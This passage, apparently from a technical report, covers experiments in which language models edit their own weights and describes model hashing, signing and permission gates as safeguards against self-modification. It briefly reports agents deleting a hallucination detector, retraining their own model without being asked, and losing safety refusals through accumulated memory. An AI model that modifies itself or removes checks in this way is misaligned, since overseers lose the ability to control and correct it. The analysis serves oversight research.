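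The size of the gain is a little misleading. Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. On Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself, Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics. Barry also found that much of Astra's search amounted to solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, by trial and error. Ordinary software solved it in a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed only an eighth as many weights.

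On Koch's account, this is self-modification only if the system is defined to include both models, because Astra did not change and Qwen did nothing to itself. A rule that forbade systems to modify *themselves* would therefore not cover two agents that edited each other. The artefact test would cover both, however small the edits.

### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues took the further step later that month, using the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 as both editor and target. They gave the model its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights, and they allowed it 20 test runs. The session blocked all training, so the model had to work out for itself which weights to change and by how much.

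The model's first successful edit shows how this works. At each layer, a language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The model compared its hidden states on 20 answers that it had finished with those on 20 that had run out of space. The difference between the two averages gave a direction *u*, scaled to length one. For each of the two matrices W through which layer 8 writes its output, the model then made the replacement

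W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W.

The term u uᵀ W is the part of the layer's output that points along *u*, so the edit weakens that part by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. The model's reasoning linked this direction to failing to stop. On 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, the model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that was only just statistically significant.

Eight further sessions followed stricter rules. Before the model could submit an edit, the researchers' software tested it on practice problems that the model could not see, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five sessions, in three of them because it had found no edit worth keeping. The other three produced these results:

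| Version | Edit | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 57.2% |
| Session 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 57.8%, within the range of chance |
| Session 2 | Subtracted five times the output along one direction in layer 63 | 61.3% |
| Session 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers that have it | 63.8% |

The best edit therefore gained 6.6 percentage points. It also cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the improvement, like the one at MIT, probably came largely from letting the model finish its answers.

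Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but this depends on the order of the edits. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without building on it. If the model had submitted the same three edits in reverse order, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then fallen to 61.3% and 57.8%. The experiment shows that the model can improve on its original version, but it does not yet show that the improvements accumulate.

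In a separate task, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself, the one with noise at 200 times the normal spread. It knew only that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical weight, found a matrix in layer 30 where the ratio was 1,397, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy went from solving no unseen problems to solving 33.0% of them, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the layer-30 matrix alone would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 did harm. The repair also raised accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. The term "self-repair" fits this case only loosely, because the undamaged model did all the reasoning.

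Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed at both tasks. Nine in ten of the 2-billion-weight model's attempts to run code ended in errors, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights and kept going even though repeated tests showed that the edited version solved nothing, before finally withdrawing everything. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the pattern rests on one complete session per task for each of the smaller models.

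The running model did not change in any of these sessions. It edited files, and the edits took effect only in the test runs it requested. Someone still had to load the new files in place of the old ones. In practice, then, a model that "rewrites itself" writes an altered version of itself. This differs from building a successor mostly in whether the new version takes over the old one's name and job. A check can block the new version after the model writes the files and before someone loads them.

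A mishap in the study shows why it helps to look at the files. In an early session, the model decided to withdraw its edit, but the code in its final message never ran, so ten altered matrices stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues count the edit as withdrawn because that was the model's decision, but it was still a change by the artefact test.

### Capability, opportunity and inclination

An AI system needs three things to modify itself. It needs the *capability* to make a change that works. It needs the *opportunity*, meaning access to the relevant files, the tools to alter them and a way to run the new version. It also needs the *inclination*, either because someone asked it to make the change or because it decided to on its own. The four experiments measured different things, though they are easy to confuse.

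| Experiment | Capability | Opportunity | Inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Measured, for harness code | Supplied by the researchers | Not measured; self-improvement was the task |
| Irregular | Measured in part; finishing the update was less reliable than proposing it | Varied between conditions | Measured, as the choice to retrain without being told to |
| Takehi and colleagues | Measured, for another model's weights | Supplied | Not measured; editing was the task |
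| Fan and colleagues | Measured, for the model's own weights | Supplied, with training blocked | Not measured; editing was the task |

Fan and colleagues opened each session with a message telling the model that the weights were its own and asking it to improve by changing them. The model's success is no evidence that a model would do this unprompted. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers only one hint about inclination, which is that it deleted the hallucination detector without being asked, though the scoring rewarded the deletion.

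Irregular's result is the best evidence on inclination, but it shows only that the agent chose to retrain a model to fix an application. The result does not show whether the agent cared that the model was also its own. Comparing agents that run on the application's model with agents that run on a different one would help to answer this. If both retrained equally often, the self-modification would look like a by-product of sharing a model. Salib's argument that capable systems will have reason to fear self-improvement would then offer little comfort, because nothing would prompt that fear in an agent that does not notice it is changing itself.

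A code commitment reduces an agent's opportunity to modify itself without changing its ability or inclination to do so. The agent may even be able to write new weights to disk, but the commitment prevents them from running. A cruder way to reduce opportunity is to keep weights and training tools away from the agent, and Irregular's findings suggest that this would help. However, this is a poor fit for an agent that maintains AI software, because it may need both.

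Relying on models' inability to modify themselves looks less safe than it did a year ago. Fan and colleagues used an open model far smaller than the leading ones, and each session behind their largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor. They recommend that a person confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it.

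## Committing to a model: what is hashed and what the digest proves

Anyone approving a new version of a model needs a way to tell it apart from every other version. A SHA-256 digest is enough for a single file. The coding agent has many files, including 140 gigabytes of weights, so its developers need a procedure that turns all of them into one digest. The premise of binding, that any change to a listed part changes the digest, depends on both this procedure and the hash function.

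### From files to one digest

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the parts. For the coding agent, these are the weights, inference code, harness, prompt template and local tools.
2. Fix an order for the parts and an exact way of writing each one as bytes.
3. Hash each part.
4. Combine the digests until a single one, the root, remains.
5. Sign the root.

The second step is easy to get wrong because two people who hash the same files in different orders will get different roots. The signing library described in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking a model's folders and files in alphabetical order of their full paths. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural network calculations, sorts a model's tensors, the named blocks of numbers that make up its weights, and hashes each one along with its number format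 and shape. The shape matters because six numbers arranged in two rows of three behave differently from the same six in three rows of two.

A careless encoding can also give two different systems the same digest. If the procedure joins each file's name to its contents without marking where the name ends, a file called "ab" containing "c" produces the same bytes as a file called "a" containing "bc". Recording the length of each name fixes this. Rounding causes a similar problem. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for valuing training data, rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing so that tiny calculation differences don't affect the digest. Any edit confined to the discarded decimals would go unnoticed. Such an edit would probably do little, but a safeguard against deliberate editing should hash the exact bytes.

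The fourth step commonly uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The developers cut the data into pieces and hash each piece to get the leaves of the tree. They then join neighbouring digests in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only the root is left. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, includes each piece's position number in its hash, so that swapping two pieces changes the root. Writing ‖ for joining and Xᵢ for piece number i, the rules are:

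leafᵢ = H(i ‖ Xᵢ)

parent = H(left ‖ right)

A Merkle tree is binding if its hash function is collision resistant, because finding a second model with the same root is at least as hard as finding a collision. If two different models, cut up in the same way, had the same root, comparing their trees from the root down towards a piece that differs would reveal a collision. At each level, either the same digest came from two different inputs, which is a collision, or the inputs match and the comparison moves down a level. The pieces at the bottom differ, so the inputs must differ at some level. The argument assumes that both trees have the same shape, so developers should record the number of pieces and label leaves differently from higher digests. Otherwise someone could pass off a pair of digests as a piece of the model.

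### One changed weight in 140 gigabytes

Cutting the coding agent's 70 billion weights into one-megabyte pieces gives 140,000 leaves of 500,000 weights each. The tree needs 18 levels above the leaves, because 17 rounds of pairing can handle at most 2¹⁷ = 131,072 leaves.

Suppose the agent changes weight number 40 billion from 0.5 to about 0.504. This is the smallest possible increase in bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, and it flips a single bit. The weight is 80 gigabytes into the data, in piece 80,000 (counting from zero). The flip changes the digest of that piece, of its parent (number 40,000 on the next level), of the parent above that (number 20,000), and so on up to the root. The other 139,999 leaves stay the same.

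If the company has stored the tree and knows which piece changed, it can calculate the new root by rehashing one megabyte and 18 pairs of digests. If it doesn't know which piece changed, it still has to read all 140 gigabytes.

The tree also lets someone prove that one piece belongs to the model without showing the rest. The verifier needs the piece, the root and the neighbouring digest at each of the 18 levels. At 32 bytes each, the neighbouring digests total 576 bytes. The verifier hashes the piece, hashes the result with each neighbour in turn, and checks that the final digest matches the root. OVIG relies on this property. It records only the roots of large objects, such as the model and the training data, on a blockchain and stores the objects themselves elsewhere.

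Comparing two stored trees from the top down also shows which pieces have changed, which a single digest cannot show. This could help the people who approve updates. If an update's description mentions only layer 63, as in one of the edits that Qwen3.5 made to itself, they can confirm that the other layers are untouched, but they still have to find out what the edit to layer 63 does.

Hashing a large model takes seconds to minutes. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the full public Llama-3.1-70B repository, which is 263 gigabytes, in 167 seconds. Signing added less than a second. Hashing was much faster when the files fitted in memory, and a 48-gigabyte model took under two seconds. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that conventional hashing of 100 gigabytes can take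 several minutes. They propose moving the work to the graphics processors that run the model. A company that restarts its agent once a day would hardly notice the delay, but it could matter to a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises.

### How developers sign models today

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a common format for signed models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a separate signature file contains a manifest of every file in the model with its digest, and one signature covers the whole manifest. The format does not require a Merkle tree, because a list of digests is also binding. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example in which a small IBM model fails verification because one configuration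 file was deleted after signing.

Red Hat also explains that signing each file separately would not be enough, because users could mix validly signed files that were never meant to go together. With the coding agent, someone could combine this month's weights with last year's looser permissions file, and every signature would still be valid.

Developers can use their own keys with this format, but the accompanying tool uses Sigstore by default. Sigstore is a signing service built for open-source software, and it spares developers from looking after long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how it works:

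1. The developer logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft.
2. The developer's computer creates a fresh pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the model's digest and sends the signature to a public log.
4. The log returns a proof that it contains the new entry. The developer no longer needs the private key.

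The log is itself a Merkle tree, and entries can be added but not removed. Google, which helped to develop the tool, argues that this rules out "split-view" attacks, in which different users receive different versions of what is supposed to be the same model. Meiklejohn and colleagues are more cautious and describe their aim as detecting misbehaviour rather than preventing it. If a thief signs a model in a company's name, the log will record the signature, but someone at the company has to notice it. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

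The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends the OpenSSF format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it and to verify the signature just before loading the model into memory. It sets out three levels of maturity. The first protects the files. The second links a model's signature to those of the models and other components it was built from, so users can trace its ancestry. The third adds signed statements about how developers made the model or how it scored on tests, which software can check against a company's rules.

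Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat released a preview of its own version of the tool in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, fewer than 2% of models used an older signing feature, according to research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues.

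### When the model is the suspected tamperer

The designers of these tools were worried about outsiders, who might replace a model on a public site or upload an imitation under a famous name. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload models through other people's accounts. In this threat model, the developer is honest and the danger arises on the way to the user.

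The commitment works equally well against a model that edits itself, because binding does not depend on who makes the change. A public log may even be more useful in this case, because an agent that gained control of every machine in the company would still have trouble erasing an entry held elsewhere.

Google's guarantee applies only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, which cannot be assumed when a coding agent may well work on it. CoSAI recognises that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, which is one reason to sign early. But an agent that wrote part of the training script could influence the weights before there is anything to sign. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed the result with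 its genuine key.

Automatic signing is also riskier when the potential attacker is an insider. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for the model-sharing site Kaggle that signs every upload in the background under the uploader's identity. Sigstore can also issue certificates to automated build jobs. Both features make signing easier for honest developers, but an agent with permission to upload a model or start a build could obtain a valid signature on its own changes without human approval.

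The company should also make the check reject any folder that contains a file missing from the manifest. IBM's instructions tell the verification tool to skip two paths used by Git, a system for tracking changes to files. A later version of the tool has an option to ignore any unlisted file in the model's folder, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An unlisted file in a downloaded model's folder might be someone's notes, but in the coding agent's folder it might be an adapter that the agent has trained, or a settings file that the inference code loads automatically.

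### Are models too random to hash?

A language model's weights have a fixed digest even though the model often answers the same question differently each time, because the weights stay the same between answers. They determine a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the inference software then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The settings that control this random choice also affect behaviour, so they belong in the manifest along with the weights.

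Some variation remains even when the software always picks the likeliest word. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics processors add in different orders. TAO hashes the weights exactly but allows small differences between calculations. The commitment also covers the permitted differences, so nobody can loosen them during a dispute. Randomness is a problem for anyone verifying an answer by recomputing it, but it does not affect the digest of the files.

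Randomness causes more trouble in training. An outsider can rebuild some ordinary software from its source code and check that the digest matches. Spoczynski and Melara point out that random steps and hardware-specific optimisations complicate this for models. Two training runs on the same data will usually end with different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. A digest can identify a set of weights, but it does not show how they were produced. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes to show this with a cryptographic record of each training step, parts of which others could later challenge.

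### Rebuilds, quantised versions and adapters

Exact digests also create work for developers. Recompiling the inference code may change its digest just because the compiler has inserted a new date. Splitting the weights into 15 files instead of 30 changes the manifest even though every weight is the same. Hashing tensors, as TAO does, would avoid the second problem, but it would not cover anything else in the files, and some model formats can contain code that runs when a program opens them. For this safeguard, hashing whole files is safer, though it requires some needless approvals.

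The Training Witnesses design includes a looser kind of digest, a fingerprint of the weights that lets a verifier judge how close one version of a model is to another. This could help investigators trace a model's history, but a company should not run a version just because its fingerprint is close to that of the approved one, since small edits can have large effects. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model, for example, changed only a tiny fraction of the weights but greatly raised the model's mathematics score.

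Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Going from two bytes per weight to one shrinks the 140-gigabyte model to 70 gigabytes and gives it a new root. CoSAI wants a separate signature for every quantised or fine-tuned version. That seems right, since even a faithful conversion changes the model slightly and the developers tested the original. Quantisation can also happen without changing the digest, because some inference software reduces the precision of the weights as it loads them. The approved files stay unchanged on disk while different weights run in memory, so the manifest also has to cover the loading settings.

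An adapter leaves the original weights and their digest unchanged. Spoczynski and Melara say a check should cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. Signing the model and adapter separately would allow someone to combine an approved model with an approved adapter that nobody had tested on it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that computes a single digest over both, so changing either one produces a new version.

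### Which version is answering?

People who use a model over the internet never see its files, and the model may change while the service keeps the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users could detect a switch from the answers alone. Classifiers trained to tell the output of four models from that of their quantised versions were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier research, similar classifiers had reached about 98% when the texts came from different models. Asking the model to identify itself was little help, because it could rarely report details such as its size, and a system prompt could instruct it to give a false name.

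Better statistical tests still have trouble with legitimate differences between deployments of the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own sampling settings, default system prompts and inference software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy may mistake those choices for a different model. A switch mid-conversation is even harder to detect, because the new model can pick up the old one's identity from the earlier text, as *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes.

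One proposal is for developers to include a published digest of every deployed snapshot in the model's name. Two versions sold as "Model 4.5" would then have different identifiers, and a safety report could state exactly which one the testers examined. The European Union has taken only a small step in this direction. AGORA, a database of AI policy, dates the adoption of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* to July 10, 2025. The accompanying form asks developers for evidence of a model's authenticity. It gives a secure hash as one example for models whose files they distribute, but for a hosted service it suggests a web address, which may stay the same when the model is updated.

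A published digest would not show that the service was running the version it identifies. An outsider without the files cannot recompute the digest, and a dishonest or hacked provider could display the approved digest while running something else. The proposal therefore includes depositing the exact files with a third party for later release. Anyone could then hash them and check the old claims, but the check might come years after any harm.

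Two methods could provide evidence sooner. The first is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded. In the Trusted Model Environment, the hardware signs the model's digest and then a second statement linking that digest to the inputs, the system prompt and the answer. The second is a cryptographic proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the intermediate values of a calculation, and the verifier checks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input. This proof assumes that the original commitment to the weights is correct, so someone still has to establish that it refers to the version the developers tested. Neither method is routinely used for individual answers. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif writes that no production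 system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version.

Published digests would be most useful against self-modification if outsiders could compare them with attested ones. Irregular's agent replaced the model behind both an application and itself. If something similar happened at a company whose own monitoring failed, a customer could spot the mismatch between the two digests. The published digest would need to cover the harness and system prompt as well as the weights, because an agent could rewrite its own permissions without changing a digest of the weights.

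## Behaviour that changes while the committed files stay the same

Developers can close some gaps in a code commitment by adding files to the manifest, but the coding agent's stored memory changes too often to be listed there. If notes in that memory can change what the agent does, the premise that the commitment covers the agent's behaviour fails.

### The interpreter argument

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from data and carries them out. Its behaviour can change even when its code stays the same, because different instructions make it do different things.

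Suppose a company uses a small program to decide which folders its staff may open. For each request, the program goes down a rules file from the top and obeys the first rule that matches. On Monday the file contains two rules:

1. Payroll folder: refuse.
2. Any folder: open.

A program applies the first rule that matches a request. Its first rule refuses access to the payroll folder, and its second allows access to any folder, so it refuses a request for payroll. If someone swaps the two lines without changing their wording, the same request matches the "any folder" rule first, and the program opens payroll. The program's digest stays the same because the rules are in a file that was not among the committed files.

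The program P takes the rules file D and a request x, and outputs P(D, x). A digest of P does not fix D. With ten folders and a choice of "open" or "refuse" for each, different rules files can give the same program 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different behaviours, of which Monday's tests covered one.

The program still sets limits. No rules file can make it send an email, because it can only open or refuse. How much the data can change a program's behaviour depends on what the instructions can express, and some fixed programs accept instructions for any computation. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for what are now called Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols as it moves along a tape. He described a universal machine U that takes a description of any machine M and M's input x, and produces M's output: U(M; x) = M(x). A universal interpreter's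 digest therefore gives almost no information about what the interpreter will compute.

### Prompts and memory as programs

A language model with fixed weights also takes instructions from data, including its own notes. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a model of this kind can be universal. They constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and showed that a suitable prompt can make it compute anything a computer can. Leaving aside how the input and output are encoded, if Γ is the transformer, then for every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

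Γ(π, x) = φ(x).

The prompt in the proof is an ordinary program, and it is the only thing that changes from one function to the next. It lists simple instructions, such as to move along a tape, write a 1, or jump to another instruction if the current symbol is 0. The model carries them out by writing down each step and rereading its earlier steps to work out what is on the tape.

Qiu and colleagues designed this network for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, so the result does not show that any commercial model works this way. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and left its weights alone. A short program fetched a prompt from an external memory and passed it to the model. The program then stored the values that the model's reply assigned, including the choice of the next prompt.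 The combination imitated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Schuurmans checked that the model answered correctly in all 29 situations it could face. But the behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle "if, then, else" instructions.

This result depended on the external memory. A model that can read only a limited amount of text and has nowhere else to store anything has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot be universal. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the program around Schuurmans's model performed part of the computation, and gives a construction in which the model keeps reading and extending its own output instead.

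Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs in this field, including that of Qiu and colleagues, do not apply to deployed models. The proofs let the model's context or numerical precision grow with the length of the job, but a deployed model has fixed limits on both. What a system built on such a model can compute depends heavily on how the harness manages the context. If the harness replaces old text with summaries, the system cannot even check whether two arbitrarily long strings match. If the harness lets the model read and write an external memory, the system can become capable of any computation. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, similarly prove that a single transformer of finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, but that an agent built from such transformers, a memory and a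 few simple tools can carry out any computation.

For the safeguard, this means that the part of the agent that is hardest to commit to can also be what makes it universal.

In practice, models are unreliable at executing programs in text. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four models on following the rules of 116 randomly generated machines, one step at a time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was less than 25% accurate from the 60th step onwards. Newer models would probably stay accurate for longer. But a coding agent can instead save a script among its notes and run it with an ordinary programming tool. Cui and colleagues point out that access to such a tool makes a system computationally universal, regardless of what the model can do alone.

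A dangerous change may not need universality. Most models could follow a one-line note telling later sessions to skip the security tests. Training might lead the model to ignore the note, whereas the folder program obeys every rule it reads. Experiments are needed to find out how well that training keeps working as the model's memory accumulates.

### Faults that notes cannot fix

Committing to an agent's harness is useful even if its notes can still change, because notes probably cannot change everything about the agent. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that lets a deployed agent rewrite its own source code, argues that changes to prompts, skills and memory cannot fix some faults. If the harness sends a message to the wrong session or runs two steps in the wrong order, better notes will not help, because ordinary code makes those decisions without reading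 the notes. A change to the code also takes effect whether or not the model complies, and its effect does not weaken as the context fills up with other text.

MOSS collects conversations that went badly and has a separate coding agent diagnose the fault, plan a repair and edit the source. It then runs the new version on the failed tasks in isolated containers. If the results are good enough, it notifies the user and waits for permission to replace the running version.

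Cai and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, using two office tasks, each in Chinese and English. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. During the test, software gave the user's permission automatically. The evidence is thin because each task was run only three times, the same four tasks were used for both the repair and the final test, and one of them accounted for nearly half of the gain.

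The repaired fault is also a poor example of one that changes to text cannot fix. One part of the repair blocked the agent from bundling several lookups into a single command, which does require code to enforce. The other part inserted a hint for the model to read when a tool returned several records at once, and a line in the system prompt might have done much the same. The test did not include a version of MOSS that could change only text.

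The argument is still sound in principle and supports committing to the harness, because a note can only change what the agent tries to do within the limits the code sets.

When MOSS installs a new version, it leaves the old conversations, memory, credentials and agent settings in place so that users keep a familiar assistant. If a bad update had affected what the agent remembered, reinstalling the earlier code would not undo that.

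### Restoring the description but not the behaviour

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this kind of partial rollback. The agent had a written self-description telling it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one telling it to be decisive and minimize caveats, then sent the agent a series of messages from a user who wanted fast, confident answers. The agent could store these messages in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory.

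A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice. The main score, from 1 to 7, measured how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | From the user's messages | 7.0 |
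| Restored | Original | From the user's messages | 5.4 |

Tallam calls the share of the change that survived the rollback the hysteresis ratio:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two thirds of the shift remained after the visible instructions had returned to normal.

This was a very small experiment, with one model (GPT-4.1 mini), one judge from the same family, five tasks and four conditions. Tallam calls it preliminary. One of the user's messages explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so the restored agent may have been respecting a recorded preference. The experiment also had no condition in which the agent built up the same memory under its original description, so it is impossible to tell how much the edited description contributed.

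The cause hardly matters for the premise of coverage. The control agent and the restored agent had the same model and self-description, so a manifest of those parts would have given the same digest for both. Yet one scored 2.0 and the other 5.4. The control agent also scored 7.0 for acknowledging uncertainty, while the restored agent scored 4.0.

### Drift in agents that learn

In Tallam's experiment, the user pushed the agent in a particular direction, whereas Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that were only trying to get better at their work. One of them, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarised the strategies that had worked. With the agent's weights still unchanged, Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those summaries in its context. It refused 99.4%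 of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The test does not separate the effect of the summaries' content from the effect of a longer prompt, so less relevant text might also have weakened the refusals. In either case, an ordinary working memory undid much of the model's safety training.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The memory of this one success had changed its policy, so a check at round 50 would have given no warning.

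Shao and colleagues also studied agents that changed other parts of themselves. The last column of the table below shows how the coding agent's manifest would apply to each case, assuming the check also rejects unlisted program files.

| What changed | Finding | Would the manifest catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | No |
| Tools the agent wrote | On average, 65.5% of test cases ended in unsafe use of a tool | Yes, as a new file |
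| Workflow code | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Yes |
| Weights, through self-training | Safety scores fell in all the models trained on their own data | Yes |

The workflow result is a good argument for including the harness in the commitment. The new workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. A reviewer could easily have missed this, but the change in the digest would at least have forced a review.

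Shao and colleagues partly restored the coding agent's refusals by telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Committing to everything

One response is to add the agent's memory to the manifest too, so that the agent could use a new note only after someone had signed it.

Suppose the coding agent writes 200 notes a day and a developer needs two minutes to judge each one. Approving them would take 400 minutes, most of a working day. Weekly batches would save some effort, but the agent couldn't use a lesson from Monday until the following week. If the developers froze the memory, the agent would forget every correction and start each job unfamiliar with the project.

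Some agents also depend on writing to memory during a task. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, an agent solved long arithmetic expressions by doing one operation at a time and storing the partly solved expression after each. On expressions with 30 operations, it was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one go. Under full commitment, a person would have to sign after every operation.

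Signing notes might not give developers much control anyway. Tallam observes that people can read what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions. The summaries that weakened the coding agent's refusals were about fixing bugs. A developer who read and approved each one would have understood the text but not foreseen its effect, so the premise of understanding would fail even though signing covered the notes.

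Committing to everything the model reads as instructions is impossible, because that includes the user's request and the web pages and program files the model opens while working. If an agent's whole input had to match an approved digest, the agent could only do jobs that someone had approved word for word.

The company could compromise by erasing the memory after each project, which limits how long a bad note can last. It could also let the agent store only certain facts, such as file names and test results, in fixed fields. These fields would have the same advantage as the folder program's rules, which is that they can express very little. Both compromises give up some of what the agent could have learned.

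### Freezing permissions and letting the agent learn

The other reply accepts that behaviour will change and fixes only what the agent is allowed to do. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in detail. Its design commits to a *seed*, a frozen statement of the agent's mandate, forbidden actions and maximum authority. The system hashes the seed and recomputes the hash at every start, so anyone can check which limits are in force. Memory, skills, tool versions and even weights stay outside the commitment and may change freely.

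A gate checks each action against the seed before the action takes effect. It classifies the action by its effects, not by its name or stated purpose. The coding agent might be allowed to read files and edit ordinary source code, but not to change tests, read secrets, alter logs or change its own policy. If the agent proposes an edit labelled "update value" that would rewrite a test, the gate classifies the edit as a test change and blocks it.

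In symbols, let π be the proposed action and σ the situation. A checker works out A(π, σ), the effects that the action could have. The seed S sets a ceiling ℓ, the effects that the operator has granted. The gate follows one rule:

allow π if and only if A(π, σ) ⊑ ℓ.

The symbol ⊑ means "requires no more authority than". The checker is *sound* if A(π, σ) always includes every effect that the action has. The checker must also treat the flow of information from one action to another as a separate effect, because reading a secret and sending a message may each be allowed, but doing one after the other could leak the secret.

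The guarantee assumes that the parts of the agent that learn cannot write to the seed, the ceiling, the stored signatures or the code of the gate and checker (the *write-set assumption*). These components are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the safeguard to hold. The operating system and hardware must enforce the write-set assumption.

Under this assumption, Qin and colleagues prove what they call a conservation theorem. Over a run of n checks,

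Pr[some executed action exceeds ℓ] ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The three terms bound the three ways in which an action could exceed the ceiling:

- δ_A(n) is the probability that the checker misses a forbidden effect at least once in n checks.
- δ_impl is the probability that an action gets around the gate through a flaw in the software or the rest of the trusted base.
- δ_hash is the probability that someone substitutes a different policy behind the same digest.

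The gate runs an action only if the effects found by the checker lie under the ceiling. If the checker was right, the gate was working and the policy was genuine, then the real effects lie under the ceiling too. A violation therefore requires at least one of these three conditions to fail, and its probability is at most the sum of the three failure probabilities. Neither the ceiling nor this sum depends on what the agent has learned. Learning does affect which actions the agent proposes, and a badly mistaken agent may propose many that the gate blocks.

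The first term can grow quickly. Suppose one in a million of the agent's actions is forbidden but passes the checker, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day. The bound is then 1% after one day, but it reaches 100% after 100 days and guarantees nothing.

Qin and colleagues also say that the remaining problem no longer grows with the agent's competence, which seems too strong. If the checker has a blind spot, a skilled agent may quickly find it where a clumsy one never would. The theorem holds for every agent only if δ_A covers the most skilled one, and a test against weaker agents would underestimate δ_A.

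### A signature to widen, none to tighten

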